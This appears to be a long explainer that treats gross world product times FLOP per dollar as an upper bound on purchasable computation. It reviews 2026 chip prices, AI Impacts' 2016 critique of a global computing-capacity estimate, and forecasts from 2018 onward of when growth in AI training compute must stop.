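# Gross world product as an upper bound on how much computation the economy could buy

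## What is the calculation, and what does it give today?

Gross world product (GWP) is the market value of all the final goods and services the world produces in a year, or the sum of every country's gross domestic product (GDP). Computation also has a market price, since cloud companies rent out chips by the hour and each chip can perform a known number of arithmetic steps in that hour. The GWP bound is GWP multiplied by the amount of computation a dollar buys, which appears to be the most computation the world could buy in a year if it bought nothing else.

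Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) have used the calculation, or a version that uses a fraction of one country's GDP, to reject estimates of how much computing hardware exists, to predict when rapid growth in the computation used for the largest AI models will end, and to estimate the most a company or state might spend on a single model. Choosing the numbers takes longer than the arithmetic, and different choices can change the answer by more than a factor of ten.

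### Amounts, speeds and prices

A floating-point operation (FLOP) is a single arithmetic step, such as one addition or one multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores in something like scientific notation. The amount of computation in a training run, which produces one AI model, is measured in FLOP. The speed of the chips that carry it out is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A year has about 3.16 × 10^7 seconds, so a machine that runs all year at 1 FLOP/s performs about 3.16 × 10^7 FLOP. Some older sources write FLOP/s as FLOPS, which looks like the plural of FLOP, and a reader who confuses a machine's speed with its yearly total will be off by a factor of about 30 million.

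FLOP per dollar is the amount of computation one dollar buys, counting both the machine's price, spread over its working life, and its running costs. Many published series measure something else. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025), for instance, charts speed per dollar of purchase price. To convert that to FLOP per dollar, one has to assume how many seconds the chip will run before it is scrapped, and add the cost of electricity and the building.

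GWP counts only final goods and services to avoid double counting. When a server maker buys a chip and sells the finished server to a cloud company, statisticians count the server but don't count the chip separately. The World Bank definition used in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product for World* gives the same total by adding up the value that each producer adds, plus product taxes and minus subsidies. GWP is an annual flow, so it excludes existing wealth, such as houses and factories built in earlier years.

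### The calculation with 2026 figures

The formula is

maximum FLOP per year = GWP × FLOP per dollar

and the units work out, since dollars per year times FLOP per dollar leaves FLOP per year.

In April, the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026) projected a GWP of $126.3 trillion for 2026 at market exchange rates. The IMF's October forecast, as reported in Voronoi's *The $128 Trillion Global Economy* (2026), is just over $128 trillion, or 1.28 × 10^14 dollars. The two forecasts differ by less than two percent, which is too little to matter here.

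Calculating FLOP per dollar requires a chip and a price. The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100, a graphics processing unit (GPU) that was the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* gives its rated speed as 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or 7.1 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI hardware, and most of the public numbers on the subject come from it. Renting an H100 cost about $2.35 an hour in spring 2026, according to Rallies' *H100 GPU Rental Rates Surge 40% to $2.35/Hour*, so a dollar bought about 3 × 10^18 FLOP at the rated speed. But real programs rarely keep a chip at that speed, and some work needs 16-bit numbers, which the chip handles half as fast. Halving the figure for each reduces it to about 0.8 × 10^18, so a round 10^18 FLOP per dollar is a reasonable working value.

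The bound is then 1.28 × 10^14 × 10^18, or about 10^32 FLOP a year, which averages about 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s.

At $2.35 an hour, one H100 costs about $20,600 a year to rent, so $128 trillion would rent 6.2 billion of them, roughly three for every four people alive. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, one of the largest users, had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025.

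### How far small choices move the answer

The calculation starts with the price of renting a chip. The October 2026 update of IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025) lists H100s at $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, a nearly fivefold difference between providers. Averages don't resolve this, because they depend on which chips are included. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a November 2026 median of $1.60 for a group that includes the H100 and several cheaper cards, and $5.45 for a group of newer chips.

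Buying chips gives more computation per dollar than renting them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the company sold 4 million chips of the H100's generation for about $100 billion, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* converts to $25,000 per chip. A chip that runs at its rated speed for four years performs 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and dividing by $25,000 gives 10^19 FLOP per dollar, more than three times the rental figure. But this price covers only the bare chip. H100 servers cost roughly $35,000 per GPU in the public listings that Epoch AI collected, and the building, cooling and electricity are extra. Epoch AI also puts a chip's working life at three to six years, so the same purchase could yield twice as much computation at the top of that range as at the bottom.

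A chip bought this year does most of its work in later years. If the world spent all $128 trillion on bare H100s on January 1, it would own 5.1 billion chips, which could perform about 3 × 10^32 FLOP by the end of December. The formula gives 1.3 × 10^33 because it counts all four years of work included in the purchase price. The world could reach that figure in a single year only by repeating the purchase every year until four years' worth of chips were running at once.

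An owner's full cost per hour avoids most of these problems. IntuitionLabs' *Data center GPU prices* gives one estimate for a rack of 72 GB300s, a recent Nvidia chip with about two and a half times the H100's 8-bit speed. The rack costs about $5.0 million to buy, $5.7 million to deploy and $240,000 to $410,000 a year to run, which works out to $2.60 to $2.90 for each hour that a chip is in use. At that cost, a dollar buys about 6.5 × 10^18 FLOP at rated speed. IntuitionLabs also reports that the big cloud companies charged between $6.88 and $14.24 per GPU-hour in September 2026. Much of the difference presumably covers idle hours, service and profit. The owner's cost is probably the better price for an upper bound, because a world that spent its whole output on computing would not need to pay a cloud company's profit.

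The bound also depends on precision, the number of bits the chip uses to store each number. Peak speed usually scales inversely with the number of bits, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, so switching from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic halves the bound and switching to 32-bit roughly quarters it. Epoch AI counts in 8-bit operations because it understands that the major laboratories now use them widely, both to train models and to run them. Our World in Data's chart uses 32-bit speeds, so multiplying a figure from one source by a figure from the other gives a result that is off by a factor of four or more, apart from any differences in price.

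There is less evidence on achieved speed. When Epoch AI tested its own performance model on one AI system, Kimi K3, a GB300 delivered about half the predicted throughput, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The test was of a finished AI system answering requests, where memory matters as much as arithmetic. It is therefore only a rough guide to how many FLOP a chip achieves in training, but half of rated speed is still a sensible assumption.

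The table combines these choices, with GWP at $128 trillion throughout.

| Chip, price and use | FLOP per dollar | Bound in FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|
| H100 rented at $6.98 an hour, 16-bit, half of rated speed | 2.6 × 10^17 | 3.3 × 10^31 |
| H100 rented at $2.35, 16-bit, half of rated speed | 7.6 × 10^17 | 9.7 × 10^31 |
| H100 rented at $2.35, 8-bit, rated speed | 3.0 × 10^18 | 3.9 × 10^32 |
| H100 rented at $1.49, 8-bit, rated speed | 4.8 × 10^18 | 6.1 × 10^32 |
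| GB300 owned at $2.75 per hour of use, 8-bit, rated speed | 6.5 × 10^18 | 8.4 × 10^32 |
| H100 bought at $25,000, four years, 8-bit, rated speed, no other costs | 1.0 × 10^19 | 1.3 × 10^33 |
| H100 bought at $25,000, six years, 8-bit, rated speed, no other costs | 1.5 × 10^19 | 1.9 × 10^33 |

The answer grows about sixtyfold from the top row to the bottom, and every row uses a price quoted in the past two years. The working figure of 10^32 is near the low end, but a ceiling should use the most favourable price and speed that anyone could plausibly get. At today's prices, the ceiling should therefore be 10^33 or a little above. The lower figure is better read as an estimate of what the money would buy under ordinary working conditions.

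The answer also depends on the date. World output in dollars rose by about eight percent between 2025 and 2026. AI chip performance per dollar has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape*. Over the longer run, AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015) found a tenfold gain roughly every four years across the previous quarter century, though progress was much slower toward the end. Rents don't necessarily fall as performance per dollar rises. The $2.35 rent for an H100 was nearly 40 percent higher than the previous October, three years after the chip came to market.

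### Which kind of dollar

Economists have two ways of adding up the output of countries with different currencies. One converts each country's GDP into dollars at the market exchange rate. The other uses purchasing-power parity (PPP), which corrects for price differences between countries. A haircut costs much less in Delhi than in Zurich, but PPP values the two about equally. Since prices tend to be lower in poorer countries, the correction raises the world total. In the IMF's April table, the PPP total for 2026 is $222.8 trillion, about 1.8 times the market-rate figure.

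For chips, the market exchange rate is a better choice than PPP. Chips trade on a world market, so a data centre in Delhi pays about the same number of dollars for a GB300 as one in Zurich, despite Delhi's lower cost of living. PPP adjusts for the lower price of local services such as haircuts, and so would credit India with purchasing power that it doesn't have over imported hardware.

Some of the cost of computation is local, so the case isn't quite complete. Builders' wages are lower in Delhi, and land may be cheaper too. But on the GB300 estimate, owning a rack for four years costs about $7 million, of which $5 million is the rack itself. A PPP adjustment could apply to at most the other 30 percent or so, and it would raise the bound by rather less than the choice between two cloud providers does.

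### Beside the machines that exist

To compare the bound with reality, we need the total speed of the world's AI chips. Epoch AI measures this in H100-equivalents, dividing each chip's rated 8-bit speed by the H100's and adding up the results. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, of which perhaps 16 million were running. The second number assumes that a chip takes three months to get from the seller to a working data centre.

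That was a year ago, and the stock is growing fast. Voronoi's *Ranked* puts shipments in the last quarter of 2025 at about 4.5 million H100-equivalents across all the sellers it covers, of which Nvidia shipped 2.96 million, or 65.5 percent. The capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. If that pace held through 2026, the sellers shipped about 22 million H100-equivalents in the first three quarters and will ship another 11 million in the fourth. Cumulative sales would then reach about 53 million by the end of December, with around 42 million in operation. A cruder method gives nearly the same total. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* reports 2.6-fold annual growth in total capacity, and 2.6 times 20 million is 52 million.

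The estimate is about 40 million H100-equivalents at work. It could easily be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, since most of Epoch AI's own ranges for chip sales are about that wide and the extrapolation adds some error. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, August 2026) gives a lower figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres, also from Epoch AI, but it seems to count individual chips, and a new chip is equivalent to more than one H100.

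Forty million H100-equivalents have a combined rated speed of about 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s. The working bound of 4 × 10^24 FLOP/s is about 50 times that speed.

This ratio makes the existing machines look closer to the bound than they are, because it compares their rated speed with a bound already discounted for 16-bit work and for programs that fall short of the rated speed. With rated 8-bit speed on both sides and an H100 at $2.35 an hour, the bound is about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP/s and the ratio is about 150. Precision and achieved speed don't affect a like-for-like ratio, because they change both sides equally, so the comparison depends only on money. Renting 40 million H100s around the clock for a year at $2.35 an hour would cost about $820 billion, and GWP is about 150 times that. Actual spending is of the same order as this rental cost. Financial Express' *Goldman Sachs pegs global AI investment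 at $1 trillion in 2026* puts the year's AI capital spending worldwide at $1.02 trillion, although that money buys chips and buildings that will last for several years.

### What a ceiling claims

The true value cannot be higher than an upper bound, but it could be far below it. If an estimate of the world's computing power is above the GWP bound, either the estimate or the numbers used to calculate the bound must be wrong. Many wrong estimates would also fall below the bound, so falling below it is only weak evidence that an estimate is right.

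The further the bound lies above the real value, the fewer wrong estimates it rules out. At 2026 prices the GWP bound allows about six billion H100s, and about 40 million are running. It would rule out a claim that the world has 50 billion, but not a claim of one billion, which is 25 times too high. Because the bound can shift sixtyfold with the choice of price and speed, an estimate that exceeds it by a factor of two or three is only weakly contradicted. The excess should be a factor of ten or more before anyone treats the estimate as refuted, unless the bound already uses the most generous price available.

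The gap between the bound and the world's actual AI hardware can also shrink. If that hardware kept growing 2.5-fold a year while GWP and chip prices stayed the same, a 150-fold gap would close in five and a half years.

The calculation makes two assumptions that the formula doesn't show. One is that the world could redirect all of its output to computers, including what is now food, rent and surgery. The other is that the price of computation stays the same at any quantity, so that the six-billionth H100 rents for $2.35 an hour, like the forty-millionth. Much smaller changes in demand already move the price. Tunguz (2026) reports that the rental price of a B200, another recent Nvidia chip, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 an hour in six weeks that spring, in a year when AI investment was less than one percent of world output.

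## Can the bound expose a wrong estimate of the world's computers?

In February 2016, the AI forecasting group AI Impacts published *Global computing capacity*, a page that uses the GWP bound to reject an estimate of the world's total computing power. The estimate was probably too high, but AI Impacts also overestimated the price of computing, perhaps tenfold or more. With a more accurate price, most of its argument against the estimate no longer holds.

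### Where the estimate came from

The closest thing to a census of the world's computers covers only 1986 to 2007. Hilbert and López (2011), in *The World’s Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, tracked 60 technologies over that period using more than 1,100 sources. To estimate computing capacity, they multiplied the number of installed devices of each kind by the speed of one device and added up the results. Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World’s Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute*, put the total at about 2 × 10^20 instructions per second in 2007, up from 7.3 × 10^14 in 1986.

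General-purpose computers, such as PCs, servers, phones and game consoles, supplied only 3 percent of the 2007 total. Almost all the rest came from graphics chips, which at the time mostly drew pictures on screens. Hilbert and López classed these chips as application-specific, along with the controllers in cars and microwave ovens. Application-specific capacity had grown 86 percent a year since 1986, while general-purpose capacity had grown 61 percent a year.

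The inventory is also weakest for the graphics chips. In their 2011 paper, Hilbert and López call the application-specific count their least complete one. They also say that their computing figures in general are less solid than those for storage and communication, because there is no agreed measure of what a computer can do. They counted instructions per second because the available statistics were in that unit. Naik and AI Impacts both later treated an instruction as roughly equal to a floating-point operation, though the two are not quite the same.

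In early 2014 Vipul Naik compiled research notes for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Naik's "guesstimate" was that the world's computers could perform 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP/s if they all ran at full capacity. Growth of 86 percent a year for seven years would turn the inventory's 2 × 10^20 into about 1.5 × 10^22, which is close to the bottom of Naik's range. The top is nearly seventy times the extrapolated figure, and the notes include no calculation for it.

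### What the machines would have cost

AI Impacts tested Naik's range by calculating what that much hardware would cost. The cheapest hardware it knew of in 2015 cost about $3 per GFLOPS (10^9 FLOP/s), or $1 a year for each GFLOPS if a machine lasts three years. The bottom of the range, 10^13 GFLOPS, would therefore cost $10^13 a year, and the top would cost $10^15. GWP was then about $8 × 10^13, so the world would have been spending between 12.5 and 1,250 percent of its output on computers, which AI Impacts rounds to 13 and 1,300 percent.

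At the same price, one dollar bought 10^9 FLOP/s for a year (3.16 × 10^7 seconds), or about 3 × 10^16 FLOP. The whole of GWP could therefore have bought at most about 2.5 × 10^30 FLOP a year, an average of 8 × 10^22 FLOP/s.

Taken strictly, the bound excludes everything in Naik's range above 8 × 10^22, the point at which the machines would have cost as much as the world produced. This is slightly more than half of the range on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolated figure of 1.5 × 10^22 would have cost 19 percent of GWP, which is hard to believe but not impossible. The excluded part of the estimate had no calculation behind it, while Hilbert and López's data support the part that remains.

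AI Impacts rejected the rest because it judged that the world could not plausibly be spending more than 10 percent of GWP on hardware. It did not show how it arrived at 10 percent, but the judgement looks safe. Market reports put hardware sales in 2015 at very roughly $300 billion to $1,500 billion, or 0.4 to 1.9 percent of GWP, which is less than a fifth of that threshold. The GWP calculation first suggested that the estimate was wrong, but actual spending is a much tighter limit. Grace (2016), in a blog post for AI Impacts called *Mysteries of global hardware*, gives those sales as the main reason for doubting the estimate.

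The bottom of Naik's range failed only narrowly. Ten percent of GWP would have bought 8 × 10^21 FLOP/s, a fifth less than Naik's lowest figure. AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* mentions a supercomputer then under construction, the L-CSC, which was expected to cost $2.39 per GFLOPS. At that price, Naik's lowest figure would have cost just under 10 percent of GWP and so would have passed.

Naik had already raised a different objection, that running every computer at full speed would take a prohibitive amount of energy. According to AI Impacts, the supercomputer Titan drew about 10 megawatts to perform 1.8 × 10^16 FLOP/s. At that efficiency, 10^22 FLOP/s would use about 50 petawatt-hours of electricity a year, while Naik thought all the world's computing used about one. But this doesn't refute an estimate of capacity, because most computers sit idle most of the time. An idle computer uses little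 electricity but costs as much to buy as a busy one, so cost is a better test of a capacity estimate than energy use.

### A second check, against wealth

Grace also checked the estimate against the world's wealth. At Naik's growth rates, the estimate would have roughly tripled in the two years to 2016, to between 3 × 10^22 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP/s. At $3 per GFLOPS, computers with that capacity would have been worth about $10^14 to $10^16. Total world wealth was about $2.5 × 10^14, so the computers would have been worth between 40 and 4,000 percent of it.

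This version uses the full $3 instead of $1 a year because wealth and the value of all installed computers are both stocks, amounts that exist at one moment. GWP is a flow, so the matching figure is the yearly cost of keeping the computers in place. Dividing the purchase price of all the machines by a single year's GWP puts the bottom of Naik's 2014 range at 37.5 percent, which is three times too high because the purchase price covers three years of spending.

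The two checks give almost the same ceiling. Wealth of $2.5 × 10^14 would buy 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s, against 8 × 10^22 from GWP. The agreement is a coincidence, because AI Impacts assumed that computers last three years, and three years of GWP happened to about equal wealth. The second check also adds little evidence, since both use the same estimate of capacity and the same price. An error in the price would make both ceilings wrong.

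Grace considered other explanations for the anomaly. Huge projects might have held most of the world's computing power and paid unusually little for it, but the price data included supercomputers, and Titan was no cheaper than the chips inside it. The figure for wealth might have been wrong, but then the comparison with GWP should not have produced the same anomaly. AI Impacts also considered whether computers last much longer than three years, and answered that capacity had been growing so fast that old machines would make up little of the total. That left Naik's estimate as the likely source of the error.

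### The replacement, and a new puzzle

AI Impacts then made its own estimate from hardware sales. If people spent $300 billion to $1,500 billion on hardware in 2015, and most of it sold at the lowest available price per FLOP/s, they bought 10^20 to 5 × 10^20 FLOP/s that year. Multiplying by three to include machines from the two previous years gives a total of 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

People don't always buy the cheapest hardware, which lowers the total. Faster growth in sales would also lower it, because earlier purchases would have been smaller. However, machines may last longer than three years, which would raise the total. AI Impacts guessed that these corrections together lowered the total by less than a factor of four, and moved the bottom of its range down to 7.5 × 10^19. But Hilbert and López had counted 2 × 10^20 in 2007, and the world's hardware had presumably not shrunk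 since. So AI Impacts raised the bottom to that figure, for a final range of 2 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP/s at the end of 2015.

That much hardware would cost 0.3 to 1.9 percent of GWP a year. Grace calls this a more plausible number, and it is, but the result was almost guaranteed because the calculation starts with spending of 0.4 to 1.9 percent of GWP, converts it to FLOP/s at $3 per GFLOPS, and then converts it back at the same price. An estimate built from real sales figures cannot exceed the GWP bound, so staying under it is no evidence that the estimate is right.

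AI Impacts also priced the 2007 inventory to see whether it too broke the bound. Computing cost about $5 per billion instructions per second in 2007, so 2 × 10^20 instructions per second were worth about $1 trillion, or 1.5 percent of that year's GWP of $66 trillion. This compares the value of all existing computers with a single year's output. Spread over a three-year life, the cost is about 0.5 percent of GWP a year, which is equally believable, so the mistake doesn't matter here.

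The replacement implied that growth had slowed sharply. If the world had 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 2007 and at most 1.5 × 10^21 nearly nine years later, capacity had grown by no more than 25 percent a year, after two decades at 61 and 86 percent. AI Impacts was surprised and suggested that either the price of computing was falling more slowly or people had become less willing to spend money on it.

Later work by AI Impacts favours the first. It found in late 2017 that the price of the cheapest computing was falling about tenfold every 10 to 16 years, rather than every four years as before. With constant spending, that would increase capacity by 15 to 26 percent a year, close to the rate needed to resolve the puzzle.

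### The price was wrong too

The same research undermined the original check. AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* estimated that GPUs cost between $0.03 and $0.30 per GFLOPS in 2017, a tenth to a hundredth of the 2015 figure. Two years of progress could not account for the drop, and AI Impacts attributed it to "error and noise". Its newer records suggest that prices had been below $1 since 2008, and it says it has not resolved the discrepancy.

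One likely cause is the size of the 2015 sample. AI Impacts had collected prices and speeds for 22 machines, including six combinations of a processor and a graphics card at $3.22 to $4.17 per GFLOPS. It said then that its examples were probably not the cheapest. An upper bound has to use the lowest price available anywhere, and the lowest price in a small sample will usually be higher than that. The 2015 and 2017 figures also measure different things. The 2015 speeds came from benchmark tests, and the prices included a processor. The 2017 figures leave out the processor and start from theoretical speeds, which AI Impacts thought could be as much as ten times too high.

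The table repeats the 2016 calculation at other prices, with GWP at $80 trillion and a three-year life throughout.

| Price per GFLOPS | GWP bound, FLOP/s | Cost of 10^22 FLOP/s, share of GWP | Cost of 10^24 FLOP/s, share of GWP | What 2015 hardware sales imply, FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | 8 × 10^22 | 12.5% | 1,250% | 3 × 10^20 to 1.5 × 10^21 |
| $1 | 2.4 × 10^23 | 4.2% | 417% | 9 × 10^20 to 4.5 × 10^21 |
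| $0.30 | 8 × 10^23 | 1.25% | 125% | 3 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^22 |
| $0.03 | 8 × 10^24 | 0.125% | 12.5% | 3 × 10^22 to 1.5 × 10^23 |

At $1, which is probably still too high, the bottom of Naik's range is well below the 10 percent line. At $0.30, the bottom of the range would cost $1 trillion a year, which is within the range of what people were spending on hardware, and the strict bound excludes only the top twentieth of Naik's range on a logarithmic scale. At $0.03, the strict bound excludes nothing. The last column also changes, because the same sales would have bought more hardware at a lower price. At $0.30, AI Impacts' method gives a range that overlaps with Naik's.

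A result above 100 percent of GWP proves that at least one input is wrong, but not which one. The calculation has three inputs (capacity, price and GWP), and an error in the price has the same effect as an error in the capacity. GWP is known to within a few percent, so the other two are about equally suspect. AI Impacts kept the price and rejected the capacity. The top of Naik's range exceeded the bound by a factor of 12.5, but AI Impacts now thinks that its price may have been off by more than that.

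A related danger is to stop looking for errors once the answer looks right. In its price research, AI Impacts describes getting unbelievable results, looking for the mistake and calculating again. It warns that the remaining errors will tend to be ones that give believable answers. This seems to have happened in 2016. Once hardware came to 0.3 to 1.9 percent of GWP, the result no longer looked wrong, and the price stayed at $3.

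### What a later count found

AI Impacts now heads the 2016 page with a notice that the page is out of date and may have been inaccurate even for 2015. The notice doesn't give the direction of any error, but it points to a newer analysis, AI Impacts' *How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023). That analysis multiplies consulting firms' estimates of each year's GPU sales by the computing speed a dollar bought that year, then subtracts the chips that have probably failed since, assuming a GPU lasts about six years. With TPUs (Google's own AI chips) added, the total for early 2023 is about 4 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range of 1.4 × 10^21 to 7.8 × 10^21.

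Even the top of that range is below 10^22, the lowest figure Naik gave for 2014. The new count leaves out ordinary processors, but these supplied little of the world's computing power in 2007, and including them would have to more than double the 2023 total to reach Naik's minimum. AI Impacts also thinks the count probably uses the chips' maximum speeds, which would make it too high if anything. So Naik's estimate seems to have been wrong, as AI Impacts concluded. The better evidence for this comes from GPU sales, which are much smaller than total hardware spending and tiny compared with GWP.

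The count also fits the slow growth that puzzled AI Impacts. An increase from 2 × 10^20 in 2007 to 4 × 10^21 in early 2023 is growth of about 21 percent a year. The comparison is loose, since one figure is in instructions and the other in floating-point operations, and if Hilbert and López overcounted graphics chips in 2007, the true growth was faster. The total capacity of AI chips has grown much faster than that, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI.

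## Can economic output tell us when growth in training compute must stop?

An upper bound far above the true value can help show when a trend must end, though it is little use for checking how many computers exist today. If the cost of the largest training run keeps growing exponentially, it must eventually exceed any budget the economy could provide, and the faster it grows, the less the date depends on the size of the budget. Forecasts in 2018 and 2022 concluded from this that a well-known trend in training compute, the computation used to train a model, had only a few years left. They were right that the trend couldn't last, but growth slowed long before the economy would have forced it to.

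### A tenfold increase every year

The trend comes from OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018), which estimated the training compute of well-known AI systems and found that the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012. Where it could, OpenAI counted the operations each system performed. Otherwise it multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming they ran at a third of their rated speed. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three.

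AlphaGo Zero, a program that DeepMind trained to play the board game Go, used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Compute that doubles every 3.4 months grows about 11.5-fold a year. AI Impacts quotes an earlier wording that gives 3.5 months, and early replies use that figure.

OpenAI expected cost to limit the trend eventually, but not soon. The largest runs used hardware that cost less than $10 million to buy, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so OpenAI wrote that "absolute limits remain far away". The gap in dollars was indeed large, more than a factor of 100,000, but spending that grows tenfold a year grows 100,000-fold in five years.

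### From a growth rate to a date

Suppose the largest run costs C dollars today and the cost grows by g orders of magnitude a year. After t years it costs C × 10^(gt). Setting that equal to a budget B and solving for t gives

years left = log10(B ÷ C) ÷ g

The rate g is the yearly growth in compute minus the yearly growth in FLOP per dollar, both in orders of magnitude. If compute grows tenfold a year and FLOP per dollar doubles, the cost grows fivefold a year, or 0.7 orders of magnitude.

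Carey (2018) did this calculation in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, two months after OpenAI published the trend. Carey's rough estimate of the cost of AlphaGo Zero was about $10 million, including preliminary experiments. DeepMind's hardware had reportedly cost up to $35 million, but it also served other projects. Renting the same chips at Google's public price would have cost $35 million for the final run alone, but Carey guessed that Google's internal cost was about a tenth of that.

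Carey set the budget at $200 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP, roughly the share the United States once devoted to the Manhattan Project. Using AI Impacts' finding that the price of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years, depending on the period, Carey calculated that the cost of the largest run was growing tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. At that rate, the cost would take 4.9 to 6.0 years to rise from $10 million to $200 billion, a factor of 20,000, or 4.3 orders of magnitude.

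Carey's footnotes contain a small error in the growth rate. They subtract the price trend from 0.97, the number of years compute took to grow tenfold, instead of from 1.03, the number of tenfold increases per year. The correct rate is one order of magnitude every 1.05 to 1.28 years, which changes the answer to 4.5 to 5.5 years. The date moves by less than half a year, so the comparisons below keep Carey's rates.

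Carey also estimated that a private company with $20 billion to spend, about the yearly research budget of Amazon or Google at the time, would run out of money in 3.5 to 4.5 years. New hardware that made computation a thousand times cheaper, on top of the usual progress, would add another three or four years. To keep the trend going much beyond a decade, economic output would have to grow tenfold or more each year. Carey called these figures upper bounds and said the trend might stop sooner, for example if AI turned out less profitable than people expected.

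OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the company expected the trend to continue for five more years on existing types of hardware. Carey thought this bold, because by then private companies would no longer be keeping up with the trend, and a government could keep up for at most another year.

### One model for the price of the US economy

Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, repeated the exercise for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. They calculated that one petaFLOPS-day cost about $450 on rented Google AI chips. A petaFLOPS-day is 10^15 operations a second for a whole day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. Extending OpenAI's trend line to the end of 2021, they projected a training run of just over a million petaFLOPS-days, which would have cost more than $450 million.

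At constant prices, the line reached $3.5 billion, the cost of the National Ignition Facility, a fusion laboratory, in October 2022. In May 2023 it reached $13.25 billion, one estimate of the cost of finding the Higgs boson. By June 2026, a single training run would cost more than the United States produces in a year.

The formula gives the same date. If US GDP grew 3 percent a year from 2019, it would be about $27 trillion in mid-2026, or 59,000 times $450 million. Growing by that factor takes nearly 16 doublings, or about four and a half years at 3.4 months per doubling.

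Lohn and Musser then allowed for computation getting cheaper. If FLOP per dollar doubled every four years, the date when the projected training cost would reach US GDP moved to November 2026. If it doubled every two years, the date moved to May 2027. They didn't think anyone would spend all of US GDP on one model, or even, in the near term, as much as the search for the Higgs boson cost. They therefore expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already.

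They also estimated whether the supply of chips would run out before the money. From figures on graphics-card sales, they estimated that 35 million AI accelerators entered data centres each year. They assumed that each accelerator would last three years and run at 1.63 × 10^14 FLOP/s, the speed Nvidia's A100 chip had achieved in tests. On those assumptions, a model on the trend line would need every accelerator in every data centre for three years by December 2025. If the true number of accelerators were ten times higher, this point would come only a year later.

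The count of 35 million was probably much too high. Lohn and Musser assumed that data centres' share of Nvidia's chips equalled their share of its revenue, and noted that this overstates the number because data-centre chips cost more. But later chips were much faster than they assumed, and the two errors roughly cancelled. Three years of deliveries at the speed they assumed come to 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP/s. Epoch AI thinks roughly 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, which would give 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP/s at half their rated 8-bit speed.

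### Why the size of the budget barely matters

The formula uses the logarithm of the budget, so a large error in the budget changes the result only modestly when the trend is fast. The table starts from Carey's $10 million and compares Carey's growth rate with a slower one from Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* They estimated the cost of hardware and energy for the final training runs of 45 leading models and found that it had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016.

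| Budget for one run | Years left at Carey's rate | Years left at 2.4-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 3.7 to 4.6 | 8.7 |
| $200 billion | 4.9 to 6.0 | 11.3 |
| $20 trillion | 7.1 to 8.8 | 16.6 |
| $128 trillion, all of GWP in 2026 | 8.0 to 9.9 | 18.7 |

Raising the budget a hundredfold, from $200 billion to $20 trillion, adds less than three years at Carey's rate but more than five at the slower one. Even all of GWP, which nobody could spend on one model, would have kept OpenAI's trend going for less than ten years. A tenfold error in the starting cost has a similarly small effect, moving the date by 1.1 to 1.4 years.

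An error in the growth rate shifts the date much more, because the time left is the remaining growth in cost, in orders of magnitude, divided by that rate. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) estimated when a single training run would cost $233 billion, 1 percent of US GDP in 2021. It started from Minerva, a Google model of June 2022 whose final training run cost an estimated $3.27 million. Costs across 124 systems had grown 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold, and at that rate a run would reach $233 billion in 2032. Costs among only the largest systems had grown 0.2 orders of magnitude a year since 2015, or about 1.6-fold, which moved the date to 2047 with the same starting cost and budget.

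Epoch AI's best guess was 2040, with a 90 percent interval of 2033 to 2062. Epoch AI assumed that the most expensive run would cost $380 million in 2025, more than the trend implied, and that costs would then grow by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Simply extrapolating the trend gave 2032, with a 90 percent interval of 2031 to 2036. That interval is narrower because it reflects uncertainty in the measured growth rate but leaves out the chance that the trend will change.

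### What the largest runs have cost

The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that it used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also estimates that the run took 246 million H100-hours and cost $490 million, but xAI's statements about the run were vague, so the figures could be well off. Dividing the estimated compute by the estimated cost gives about 10^18 FLOP per dollar, the same as the working value for the GWP bound at 2026 rents.

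If training compute had followed the CSET version of OpenAI's trend line, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 5 × 10^29 FLOP and cost $2.4 trillion at constant prices. Grok 4 used about a thousandth of that compute and cost about a five-thousandth as much, because a dollar bought about five times as much computation as it did at Lohn and Musser's 2021 price. The price of computation fell faster than in even their most generous case, but using the faster rate in their formula would only delay the point at which the cost of a run reaches US GDP to the second half of 2027.

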